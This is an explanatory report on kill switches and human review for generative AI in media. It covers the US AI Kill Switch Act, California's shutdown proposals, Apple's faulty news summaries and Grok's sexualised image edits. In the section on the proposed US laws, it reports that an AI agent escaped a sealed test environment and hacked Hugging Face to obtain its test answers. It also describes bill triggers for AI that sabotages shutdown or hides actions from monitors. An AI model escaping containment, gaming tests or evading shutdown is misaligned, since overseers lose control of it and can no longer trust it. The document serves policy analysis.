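# Kill switches and human review as safeguards for generative AI in media

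## What the two safeguards are and where they can act

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video. Publishers, broadcasters and online platforms use them to summarise, translate and illustrate articles and to answer readers' questions about them. The systems also make mistakes, and an invented quotation or a convincing picture of an event that never happened can reach a large audience within minutes. Lawmakers, unions and newsrooms often propose two safeguards against such errors. One is a kill switch, a technical and organisational means of stopping an AI system, or part of it, quickly and on demand. The other is a human-in-the-loop rule, under which nothing the system produces takes effect until a person has approved it.

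A kill switch stops the whole system, usually after something has gone wrong. It prevents further faulty summaries but doesn't remove those already published. Under a human-in-the-loop rule, the system can keep running, but each summary waits in a queue until someone approves it. A newsroom could easily have one safeguard without the other, and if it has only the kill switch, it will probably learn of its errors from readers.

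### Degrees of stopping

Most serious proposals for a kill switch describe a range of measures rather than a single off button. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, listed five that a developer could take once a model is in use: restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model (throttling), remove or filter a capability, forbid a type of use, or shut the model down. Throttling slows a system's output without stopping it, and they suggested it as a way to reduce how fast someone could produce misinformation.

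They illustrated the idea with an invented case. A company raises the number of requests customers may send its model each hour, and journalists later discover that political operatives have been using the model to destabilise a small country's government. The company keeps the model running but brings back the old hourly limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its monitoring.

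American legislators have since borrowed both the idea and the name. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, treats stopping inference (running a trained model to produce an output) as a separate capability from ending users' access, suspending one account and shutting the technology down.

### In the loop and on the loop

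In news, "human in the loop" often means that an editor reviews and corrects the AI's output, according to Simon, in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*. The European Commission's expert group on AI gave a looser definition in 2019, "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which the law firm Kramer Levin quotes in *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. Under that definition, an editor who could have opened a summary but never did would still count as being in the loop. The stricter sense, in which the item waits for approval, is the one that matters for a publication rule.

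A human *on* the loop instead watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model text from an American journalism institute, allows both arrangements. Under it, journalists strive to verify AI-made material before readers see it, but chatbot answers may go out without prior review if the editorial team regularly monitors the tool. It is hard to see how a chatbot could work otherwise, since readers will not wait for an editor to check each answer.

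The choice between the two depends partly on volume. Simon points out that publishers buy AI largely for its scale, and that requiring a person to validate every output removes much of that scale. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders and experts in 13 countries, reports that the Indian news site Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff must review because the close reading was wearing them out.

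Monitoring a system's overall output can reveal patterns that item-by-item approval misses. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that nobody can tell from one translated text whether a system favours male pronouns, but anyone can tell from 10,000. An editor who approves each translation individually could let that bias through every time. The two arrangements therefore catch different errors, and a newsroom may want both.

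### One summary on its way to the reader

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that the council will vote next month on closing a library. An AI tool condenses the report to three sentences, one of which states that the library has closed. The summary then moves down the content pipeline, which runs from the model developer through the application, publisher, syndicator and platform to the audience and the copies they make. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente (2023) argued in *Regulating Transparency in Audiovisual Generative AI* for a "pipeline of responsibility" along much the same route, because no single law or regulator could deal with the risks at one point.

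The first party that can act is the model developer, which runs the inference on its own computers or a cloud company's. Its staff can block certain outputs, slow a customer's access, cut the customer off or take the whole model offline. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves most of these powers in its *Usage Policy*. Since 12 November 2026 it has needed only to suspect a violation before using them, whereas the previous version referred to learning of one. These powers would do little about the false sentence on the library. The developer has no easy way to know that the library is still open, and cutting the newspaper off would not remove the sentence from the newspaper's site.

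A developer can also require its customers to review what they publish, and for a time Anthropic did so for some media content. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed media content that customers generate and publish automatically as a high-risk use, for which a qualified professional had to check material before release. This requirement applied only to customers who gave advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. For other content, Anthropic called human review "strongly encouraged but not mandatory", so review of a council news summary may well have been voluntary. Anthropic took automated news content off the high-risk list in the November version, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The review rule now covers advice and decisions about individuals in areas such as health, credit, housing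 and employment.

The application comes next. This software sends the article to the model and puts the answer into the newspaper's publishing system. Whoever maintains it can turn the summary feature off, or send summaries to a drafts folder instead of straight to the page. This is probably the best place to stop the tool for a fault like this one, because everything else in the newsroom keeps running. But the newspaper often does not control the application. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation, reviewed 30 papers for *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* and reported that most of the contracts examined for 16 AI tools let the developer change the terms without notice. Turning the feature off also does not affect summaries it has already sent out.

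The publisher is the first point at which someone who knows the story can check the summary. An editor who compares its three sentences with the article should see the mistake in under a minute. The publisher also carries editorial responsibility, meaning that a named person or organisation is accountable for what is published. Since August 2026, European Union law has exempted AI-written text from a labelling duty where such a person or organisation has reviewed it and takes that responsibility.

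Practice at this stage varies. The Texas Tribune has promised not to publish AI-generated text without a "rigorous verification and editing process", according to OpenNews, a network for people who work on technology in newsrooms. According to Simon, the German tabloid Express runs its largely AI-made articles under an invented byline, Klara Indernach, with a note naming the editor responsible for checking them. Rappler, in the Philippines, creates a summary only when a reader clicks a button, so no editor can approve it beforehand. It warns readers that the summary may contain errors.

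If the editor misses the error, the publisher can still correct or withdraw the summary on its own site. By then a syndicator, a company that supplies one outlet's material to others, may have passed it on. The syndicator can check the material it receives, though it may assume that the publisher has already done so. It can also tell its clients to stop using an item. News agencies have long called this "killing" a story, but it is different from using a kill switch. Each client then has to act on the notice itself, and printed copies can't be recalled.

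Platforms carry the summary to most of the people who see it. A social network or search company can remove the item or show it to fewer people. Platforms also use human review, but it comes late. Verfassungsblog (2025), a journal of constitutional law, notes that under the EU's platform rules the first decision on a post may be automatic, with qualified staff involved only afterwards. Platforms also make their own summaries. Ole Reissmann, director of AI at *Der Spiegel*, complained to the Reuters Institute that outside AI systems take the magazine's journalism apart, reassemble it and attach the magazine's name. This restarts the pipeline with another model and application, producing a text that the magazine's editors have not approved.

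The reader's copy comes last, such as a screenshot in a family chat, a saved page, or a paragraph pasted into an email. Nobody earlier in the chain can stop or review it, and a correction on the newspaper's website will not change it. Labels do not reliably survive copying and sharing. Gregory and Vazquez Llorente note that people can crop or mask visible marks, and that many social media platforms strip the descriptive data from files before posting them. They were writing about pictures, sound and video, but a screenshot of text is also a picture.

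### Five actions that people call switching it off

After a bad incident, a demand to "switch it off" can mean any of five actions. Different people are responsible for them, and each leaves something running or in circulation.

| Action | Who can usually take it | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a model | The model developer | All output from that model, for every customer | Published items, other models, any copies of the model that others hold |
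| Disabling one feature | The application maker or platform | One function, such as news summaries | The rest of the product and the summaries already made |
| Suspending one user | The model developer or application maker | That customer's access | Everyone else's use, and the same customer's use of a rival model |
| Withdrawing one publication | The publisher | The item in its original place | The tool that made it and copies elsewhere |
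| Taking down copies | Platforms, website hosts and syndication clients | Each copy that someone finds and removes | Private copies, undiscovered copies and the tool |

Apple took the second course in January 2025, when it suspended AI-generated news alerts that had attributed a false report to the BBC, one of several errors that the law firm Bird & Bird recounts in *Authors versus algorithms*. The rest of the iPhone kept working. Suspending a user is better suited to cases where the tool works as the customer wants but the customer uses it to do harm. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Suspending such users is more precise than disabling a feature for everyone, although they can try another company's model.

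Shutting down a model is the bluntest of the five, and it interrupts every hospital, school and software firm that relies on the same model, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallback systems for their customers in advance. A shutdown also removes nothing from the public record. Their list of corrections, like the one in the House bill, covers access to a system and what the system can do. Neither list includes withdrawal or takedown (the removal of an item already published), which depend on editors, platforms and courts. In the library case, only these actions would remove the false sentence.

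### Four questions for every case

The terms "kill switch" and "human review" each cover different arrangements, so it helps to ask of each law, contract or incident who holds the control, what triggers it, what it stops, and who checks that it works.

Under the House bill, the developer would hold the switch, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order its use after a serious incident, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct. The order could stop anything from one account to the whole technology, and the Secretary would verify compliance through audits or inspections. The bill was not written for errors like a false sentence about a library, which would fall far short of a serious incident.

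Review rules tend to be vaguer, especially on the first and last questions. A newsroom may name a reviewer who has neither the source article nor the time to read it. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* observes that the phrase "human in the loop" reveals very little about what that person can see, decide or change. Anthropic's current rule for high-risk advice is more exact than most. It requires the reviewer to have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and the authority to change it before anyone relies on it. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation found that newsroom policies prioritize human verification but that few make it concrete or include clear oversight mechanisms.

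The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, advises that oversight of automated decisions should be proportionate to the risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people is high and lighter ones elsewhere. By that standard, a report that someone has been arrested should go through a more formal review than a football score.

Critics object that neither safeguard can be enforced once content passes through many hands. They argue that copies remain after the system that made them is shut down, and that an outsider can seldom tell whether a reviewer checked the content or just clicked to approve it. O'Brien and colleagues accept part of the objection for models that anyone can download and run, where they call their own restrictions "largely unenforceable".

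## Proposed US laws requiring a shutdown capability in AI models

No US federal law requires AI developers to be able to shut down their own models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such a law in July 2026 after two incidents that summer.

In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model could find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month.

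In July an AI agent built on OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions to get the answers to its test. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

The bill is aimed at AI systems that escape human control. It does not mention news, elections or deepfakes, so whether it would ever apply to media depends on its definitions.

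### What companies would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. Under the rules, companies within the bill's scope would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the technology
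- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives does not define a shutdown, and it is not obvious how one differs from stopping a model's inference. Perhaps a company that stops inference can restart the model within minutes, while a shutdown also takes down the agents and tools around it. CISA would have to settle the difference in its rules. Suspension is the most precise of the four abilities, and it can apply to a pattern of use that spans several customers. For example, a company might block every request to imitate a certain candidate's voice.

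The department must also consider requiring a graduated set of responses for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model's output, restrict access, reduce the computing power behind it, disable one capability, suspend the technology or shut it down. It might also move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, so a publisher could get its summaries from an older model for a few weeks. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors said the act would "authorize and establish" such a framework, but the text only requires the department to consider one.

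The bill does not require a company to test its switch before an emergency. CISA could add a test to its rules, but without one a company could rely for years on a switch that nobody had tried. The timetable is also odd, because CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, three months more than it would get to issue the mandatory rules.

Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that a shutdown capability is "costly and burdensome" to build and that existing systems don't necessarily have one (*AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*).

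### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company must also operate the technology or a system that incorporates it, offer the technology to others (for example, as a hosted service), and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

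These conditions exclude almost every newsroom. A newspaper's website chatbot may well incorporate a covered model, but it won't earn the paper $500 million. Bhargava reads the bill as directed at the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them. The act would therefore cover a news app's summary feature mainly through the company that supplies the model. A cheap face-swapping app might not be covered at all, however much harm it did, if its model cost less than $100 million to develop.

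The revenue condition, which refers to revenue from "such technology" in the previous year, may also leave a gap. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model released in March would fall outside the act until the following January, and developers often replace their models within a year. The gap mostly disappears if the phrase means all of a company's covered models together.

The department could close the gap itself, because it must update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and every year after that. The updates must take account of national security, the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities and how developers make their models available. The department could therefore raise or lower the $100 million and $500 million figures without going back to Congress.

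The department could not remove the exemption for organisations that use or offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. The exemption makes little difference at present because hardly any non-commercial services reach the $500 million revenue threshold. It would matter more if the department lowered the threshold, because a non-profit fact-checking service, for example, might then depend on it.

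### What counts as a covered incident

The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", and the bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
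- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the trained parameters that make up the model).

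Only unintended conduct has to reach a minimum level of harm, so a system that hid one trivial action from a monitoring tool would meet the definition of concealment even if it harmed no one.

The definition excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during other structured testing. This is awkward for the sponsors, who presented the bill as a response to both of that summer's incidents. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department might argue that the test ended once the agent got out. That would be a reasonable argument for red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured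 testing", and a company facing an order would surely contest the point.

The June episode doesn't fit much better. Researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but accounts of the episode mention no deaths, no concealment and no system pursuing its own goals. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power over models "that the government deems too dangerous". The power in the bill is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. An administration worried about future misuse might still have to rely on export law.

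### From order to penalty

Suppose a news agency's AI agent, running on a covered model, disables the tool that monitors it, and the developer finds out on 20 February. The developer has 15 days to report this to the department. The department can act sooner if it learns of the incident another way. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary concludes that this was a covered incident and, at noon on 1 March, orders the developer to stop inference. Because the order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, the Secretary might instead have suspended only the agency's account.

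The developer must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic record of how the system ran) so investigators can work out what happened. It must notify operators and users of the order, as far as practicable, and explain how the order might affect them. After stopping the model, the developer confirms the shutdown to the department, which verifies compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

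If the developer disagrees with the order, it has until noon on 3 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request fails if the Secretary has not answered by 8 March. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., by 30 April. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

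Defying the order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain the required capability. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. Before imposing a penalty, the department must give notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and weigh the company's culpability, past violations and good faith. It can also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue. A company that corrects a minor violation or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it faces no penalty.

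Under the bill, federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. The news agency in this example would learn of the order from its supplier, but its reporters could not use those laws to obtain the developer's incident report.

### Deepfakes and false news summaries

Suppose a political group uses a covered video model to make 5,000 fake clips of a candidate withdrawing from a race, and the clips spread on the eve of the vote. This would probably not count as a covered incident, even if the clips decided the election. The model did what its user asked and didn't resist a shutdown or hide anything from a monitor. A changed election result is also neither a death nor, in itself, an economic loss.

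The bill's examples suggest that loss of control means the system itself acting against its instructions. The definition could be read more broadly, since it covers any goal that the developer or operator did not intend, and a developer that bans election deepfakes presumably doesn't intend its model to make them. But then every user who got a model to break its rules would cause a covered incident, and developers might have to send the department thousands of reports.

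False news summaries fit the category of unintended conduct more easily, since neither the developer nor the publisher wants them, but they may not meet the harm threshold. A false report that a bank had failed might meet it if customers rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed. The department would then have to decide how much of the damage the summary had caused, and the bill contains no method for doing so. It is also unclear whether a fall in share price that reverses by the evening counts as damage, or whether a thousand small errors can count together as one incident.

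Deaths would be easier to count than losses but no easier to attribute. If a summary gave the wrong evacuation route during a wildfire, someone would have to separate its effect from the effects of the other sources people had consulted.

The requirement that developers be able to suspend users is much more relevant to media. It covers any account that poses a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, with no minimum level of harm. A developer that prohibits election deepfakes would need to be able to cut off a group that made them. However, the bill doesn't oblige the developer to use this ability against people who make deepfakes, and the Secretary's emergency power to order a suspension still depends on a covered incident.

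Both the Secretary and the company may identify risky accounts. If the Secretary flagged an account for breaching the terms of service when no incident had occurred, no provision clearly requires the company to suspend it. But the company might not want to refuse, because the Secretary's department can fine it $2 million a day. If the account belonged to a newsroom or a campaign, its owner would probably object on free-speech grounds.

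### The bill's prospects

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the chamber, on 18 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse, but Lieu could reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control.

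Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose original version would prevent states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits and openness about risks. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but she has not yet published the bill text. Lieu also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further. The outcome matters most to California, where many of the largest AI companies are based and where the governor now wants a state shutdown law.

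### California's route to a shutdown power

California legislators passed a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu and Moran proposed their federal bill. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The federal bill applies later, once a company offers its technology to others.

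SB 1047 was also clearer than the federal bill about copies. Its final text defined a full shutdown as halting a model's training, as well as the model itself and its modified versions if the developer controlled them. Developers did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. The federal bill has no such explicit limit, although CISA must consider how developers release their weights when it revises the definitions. When Lieu argued for the bill on television in August, he spoke of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which stay under the developer's control (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

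Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction*, he objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. But he also announced that experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on a scientific analysis of what the most advanced models can do (Governor of California, 2024).

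Newsom revived the idea on 18 September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits, CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, but it did not yet require a shutoff. Five days later he named a panel of four, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University. The proposals before the panel included placing independent verifiers inside AI companies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

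California published its recommendations on 18 November. They would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These powers, like the federal ones, concern catastrophic risk. The announcement lists deepfakes among the subjects that other California laws already address.

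In some respects the recommendations are stricter than the federal bill. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, which would address the concern about untested switches. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, while current California law and the federal bill both set the limit at 15 days. But the state's shutdown power would apply only when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

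From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations. Newsom will soon leave office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The dispute over who may order a shutdown

Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a way to shut down AI models. Most of the disagreement is over who should be allowed to order a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

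The federal bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the person who decides on a shutdown, though it is debatable whether the Secretary is the right choice. A developer knows its own system best and can act within minutes, but it loses money for every hour the model is off. A government department has no such financial interest, but it may struggle to tell an ordinary software fault from a loss of control. California's recommendations would give the company the first chance to act, while the federal bill would let the Secretary issue an order without waiting for the company to refuse.

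Lieu replies that the government already stops models and needs a better way to do it. His office complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June, and he wants to give the government a clear authority and process. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) likewise treats that episode as evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. The argument for a proper procedure is strong, since the export controls affected every user when the government meant to restrict only some. It would be stronger if the bill's definitions clearly covered what happened in June.

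A company could also have to answer to both federal and state governments. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu has asked the industry whether it would rather have Washington or 50 separate states write the rules. But he would let states keep stricter rules than the federal ones, so his approach wouldn't guarantee a single decision-maker.

Critics also find the triggers too vague. The Bureau of AI, in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, argues that the California and federal proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. The federal bill defines its triggers, but some of the definitions are very broad, including misbehaviour in "another high-stakes context". The bill's text lets CISA update only the definitions of covered companies and technology, not the definition of an incident, although Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which security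 incidents the bill covers. The sponsors' main answer is that the response has to match the severity of the incident, so a marginal case should lead to a mild restriction. That limits the damage a vague trigger can do, but companies still wouldn't know in advance when the government may step in.

Vagueness is more worrying when a political appointee interprets the law. An administration that disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could call them an unintended goal in a high-stakes context, such as an election, and order the developer to restrict the model. The same Secretary would then rule on the developer's petition. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the election might be over before a court heard the case.

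The bill does contain some checks, as the order must be proportionate, the Secretary must report to Congress, and the developer can go to court. The duty to consult is a weaker check, because both officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president. None of the supporters quoted in the sponsors' announcement addressed political misuse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote that Congress should ensure that "humans remain the ones who can say stop", but the objection is about which humans should have that power. Requiring a judge to approve any order within a few days would address that objection more directly.

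The danger to services that depend on a model is easier to demonstrate, because Anthropic's customers experienced it in June. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same concern about the bill. A newsroom that uses one model to transcribe interviews, translate articles, search its archive and write summaries would lose all of these functions if the developer had to stop inference.

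Supporters point to the graduated measures, which include moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, also argues that customers will prefer developers who can control their systems, and that these developers will "ship faster". He may be right in the long run, but during a shutdown a newsroom would depend on whatever backup it had arranged. The bill doesn't require anyone to keep a backup ready, and users would learn of an order only after the Secretary had issued it.

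Bhargava says that some companies already ask AI suppliers for the contractual right to stop a system themselves. This right is probably more useful to a publisher than the federal bill, because the publisher could switch off a faulty summary tool over an error far too small for the Department of Homeland Security to act on.

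## Switching off a feature: Apple's news summaries and Grok's image editing

A contractual right to stop a supplier's tool helps a publisher only if the publisher is the supplier's customer. Publishers had no such contract with Apple when it began using AI to shorten their news alerts on iPhones in late 2024, so they had to ask Apple to stop. A year later, people whose photographs strangers had altered with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, were in much the same position.

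Both operators restricted their features under public pressure. Apple took about six weeks to switch off its news summaries. X and its sister company xAI, which develops Grok, imposed their first technical limits after eleven days but were still adding to them months later.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple's feature condensed several notifications into a line or two. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood that a small Apple model did this on the phone itself. An editor wrote and approved an alert, the publisher sent it, and the phone then reworded it and showed the result under the publisher's logo.

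In mid-December 2024 one of these alerts falsely told some BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Willison also noted that the feature had shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC complained to Apple in December but got no response until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

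Later false alerts said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). The BBC story behind the Nadal alert was about a different player.

Apple gave publishers no setting to exempt their alerts from the summaries. A correction wouldn't have helped, because the headline they had sent was right. They could only complain or stop sending alerts to iPhones. Readers could turn the summaries off, but those who trusted the BBC's logo had little reason to.

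In January 2025 Apple offered an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. Critics replied that this did not go far enough, and the update would have labelled false summaries more clearly without removing them. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature. On 16 January, after another faulty summary, of Washington Post content, Apple announced that it would disable summaries for all news and entertainment apps. Summaries for other apps remained, but in italics. ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* reported that users also got a quicker way to turn off summaries for a single app.

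The announcement did not stop the summaries for everyone at once. Apple first made the change in a test version of iOS 18.3, then released the update to the public on 27 January. Phones without the update presumably kept summarising the news. It is unclear whether Apple had a faster way to stop a model running on so many phones.

Apple brought back news summaries in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users had to select the news category themselves, and Apple warned on the settings screen that a summary might change a headline's meaning. Reporters Without Borders had wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Apple fell well short of that standard and left readers to check the summaries for errors.

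Willison concluded from the episode that nobody should let a language model summarize headlines without human review. But an editor had already approved each alert before the phone reworded it. A second review would have had to come after the rewording, and no newsroom could check text generated on millions of phones. For a feature built this way, an off switch is much more practical than human review.

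### Three ways to reach Grok

The most detailed public account of the Grok case is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. It distinguishes three services:

- the @Grok account on X, which replies in public when a user tags it
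- Grok on X, a chatbot inside the social network
- the standalone Grok app and website, which people can use without going through X

Pictures that users made through @Grok in a public thread were visible to everyone by default. Other people could see pictures from the other two services only if the user shared a link. A limit on @Grok therefore did more to stop people publishing images than to stop them making images in private.

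xAI gave @Grok the ability to generate images in March 2025 and to edit them about a month later. In July it introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a real person's face. Then, on 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and post the result back to X.

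Within days, users were making sexualised images of real women and children. X Corp., which runs X, told the commissioner that it started its crisis protocol on 28 December, soon after it learned of the problem. Staff searched for offending images and took action against the users who had made them.

xAI had not assessed the privacy risks of @Grok separately before launch. It reasoned that the account was just another way to reach functions that already existed. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok also published the result to everyone in the thread. xAI had considered the possibility of malicious use, but rated the periodic creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

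X first responded publicly by warning users, while the editing tool kept running. At the start of January, its safety team said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Journalists who sent questions initially received only the reply "legacy media lies", the American broadcaster PBS reported.

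### The limits of January 2026

The companies then restricted the tool in stages, by subscription, function and country. The dates below come from their public statements and from what they told the Canadian commissioner.

| Date | @Grok account | Grok on X | App and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Image generation for paying subscribers only; block on sexualised images of identifiable people | No new limit reported | No new limit reported |
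| 14 January | Public announcement that nobody, paying or not, can edit real people into revealing clothing; country blocks | Block on sexualised images extended here; country blocks | Block on sexualised images extended here; no country block announced |
| Reported in June | No further limit specific to this service | No further limit specific to this service | No images or video for free users in the Imagine tab; tighter limits for them in chat |

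The subscription limit reduced the number of people who could use the function and made the remaining users easier to identify, but it did not make a paying customer's request less harmful. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, pointed out that the tool still has to decide which edits to allow. The limit on what the tool could do addressed this directly.

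The country blocks applied where images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing were illegal. X's statement, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, covered "the Grok account" and "Grok in X" but did not mention the app or website. Blocking by the user's location also gives limited protection to the person in the picture, who may live in another country.

Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok in January, without waiting for X to fix the problem, PBS reported. Their blocks were much broader than X's, since they also cut off people who wanted help with homework or a translation.

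It is unclear when the restrictions started working. The companies introduced the first technical limits on 8 January, eleven days after starting their crisis protocol, and extended the main block to all three services on 14 January. But the next day The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports suggesting that people could still make the images X said it had blocked.

In March, X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear how many violations there had been before the cut, and that xAI had supplied no measurements for its app and website. A Wired investigation found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's website in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

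The Wired finding shows that X failed to remove images, but not necessarily that Grok was still making new ones, since users could have made them before the limits. Tests by Reuters are more direct evidence about the tool. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Apple had disabled a whole category of summaries, which is simple to check. X and xAI left image editing on and tried to block harmful requests, so outsiders had to keep testing whether the block worked.

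### How many images Grok produced

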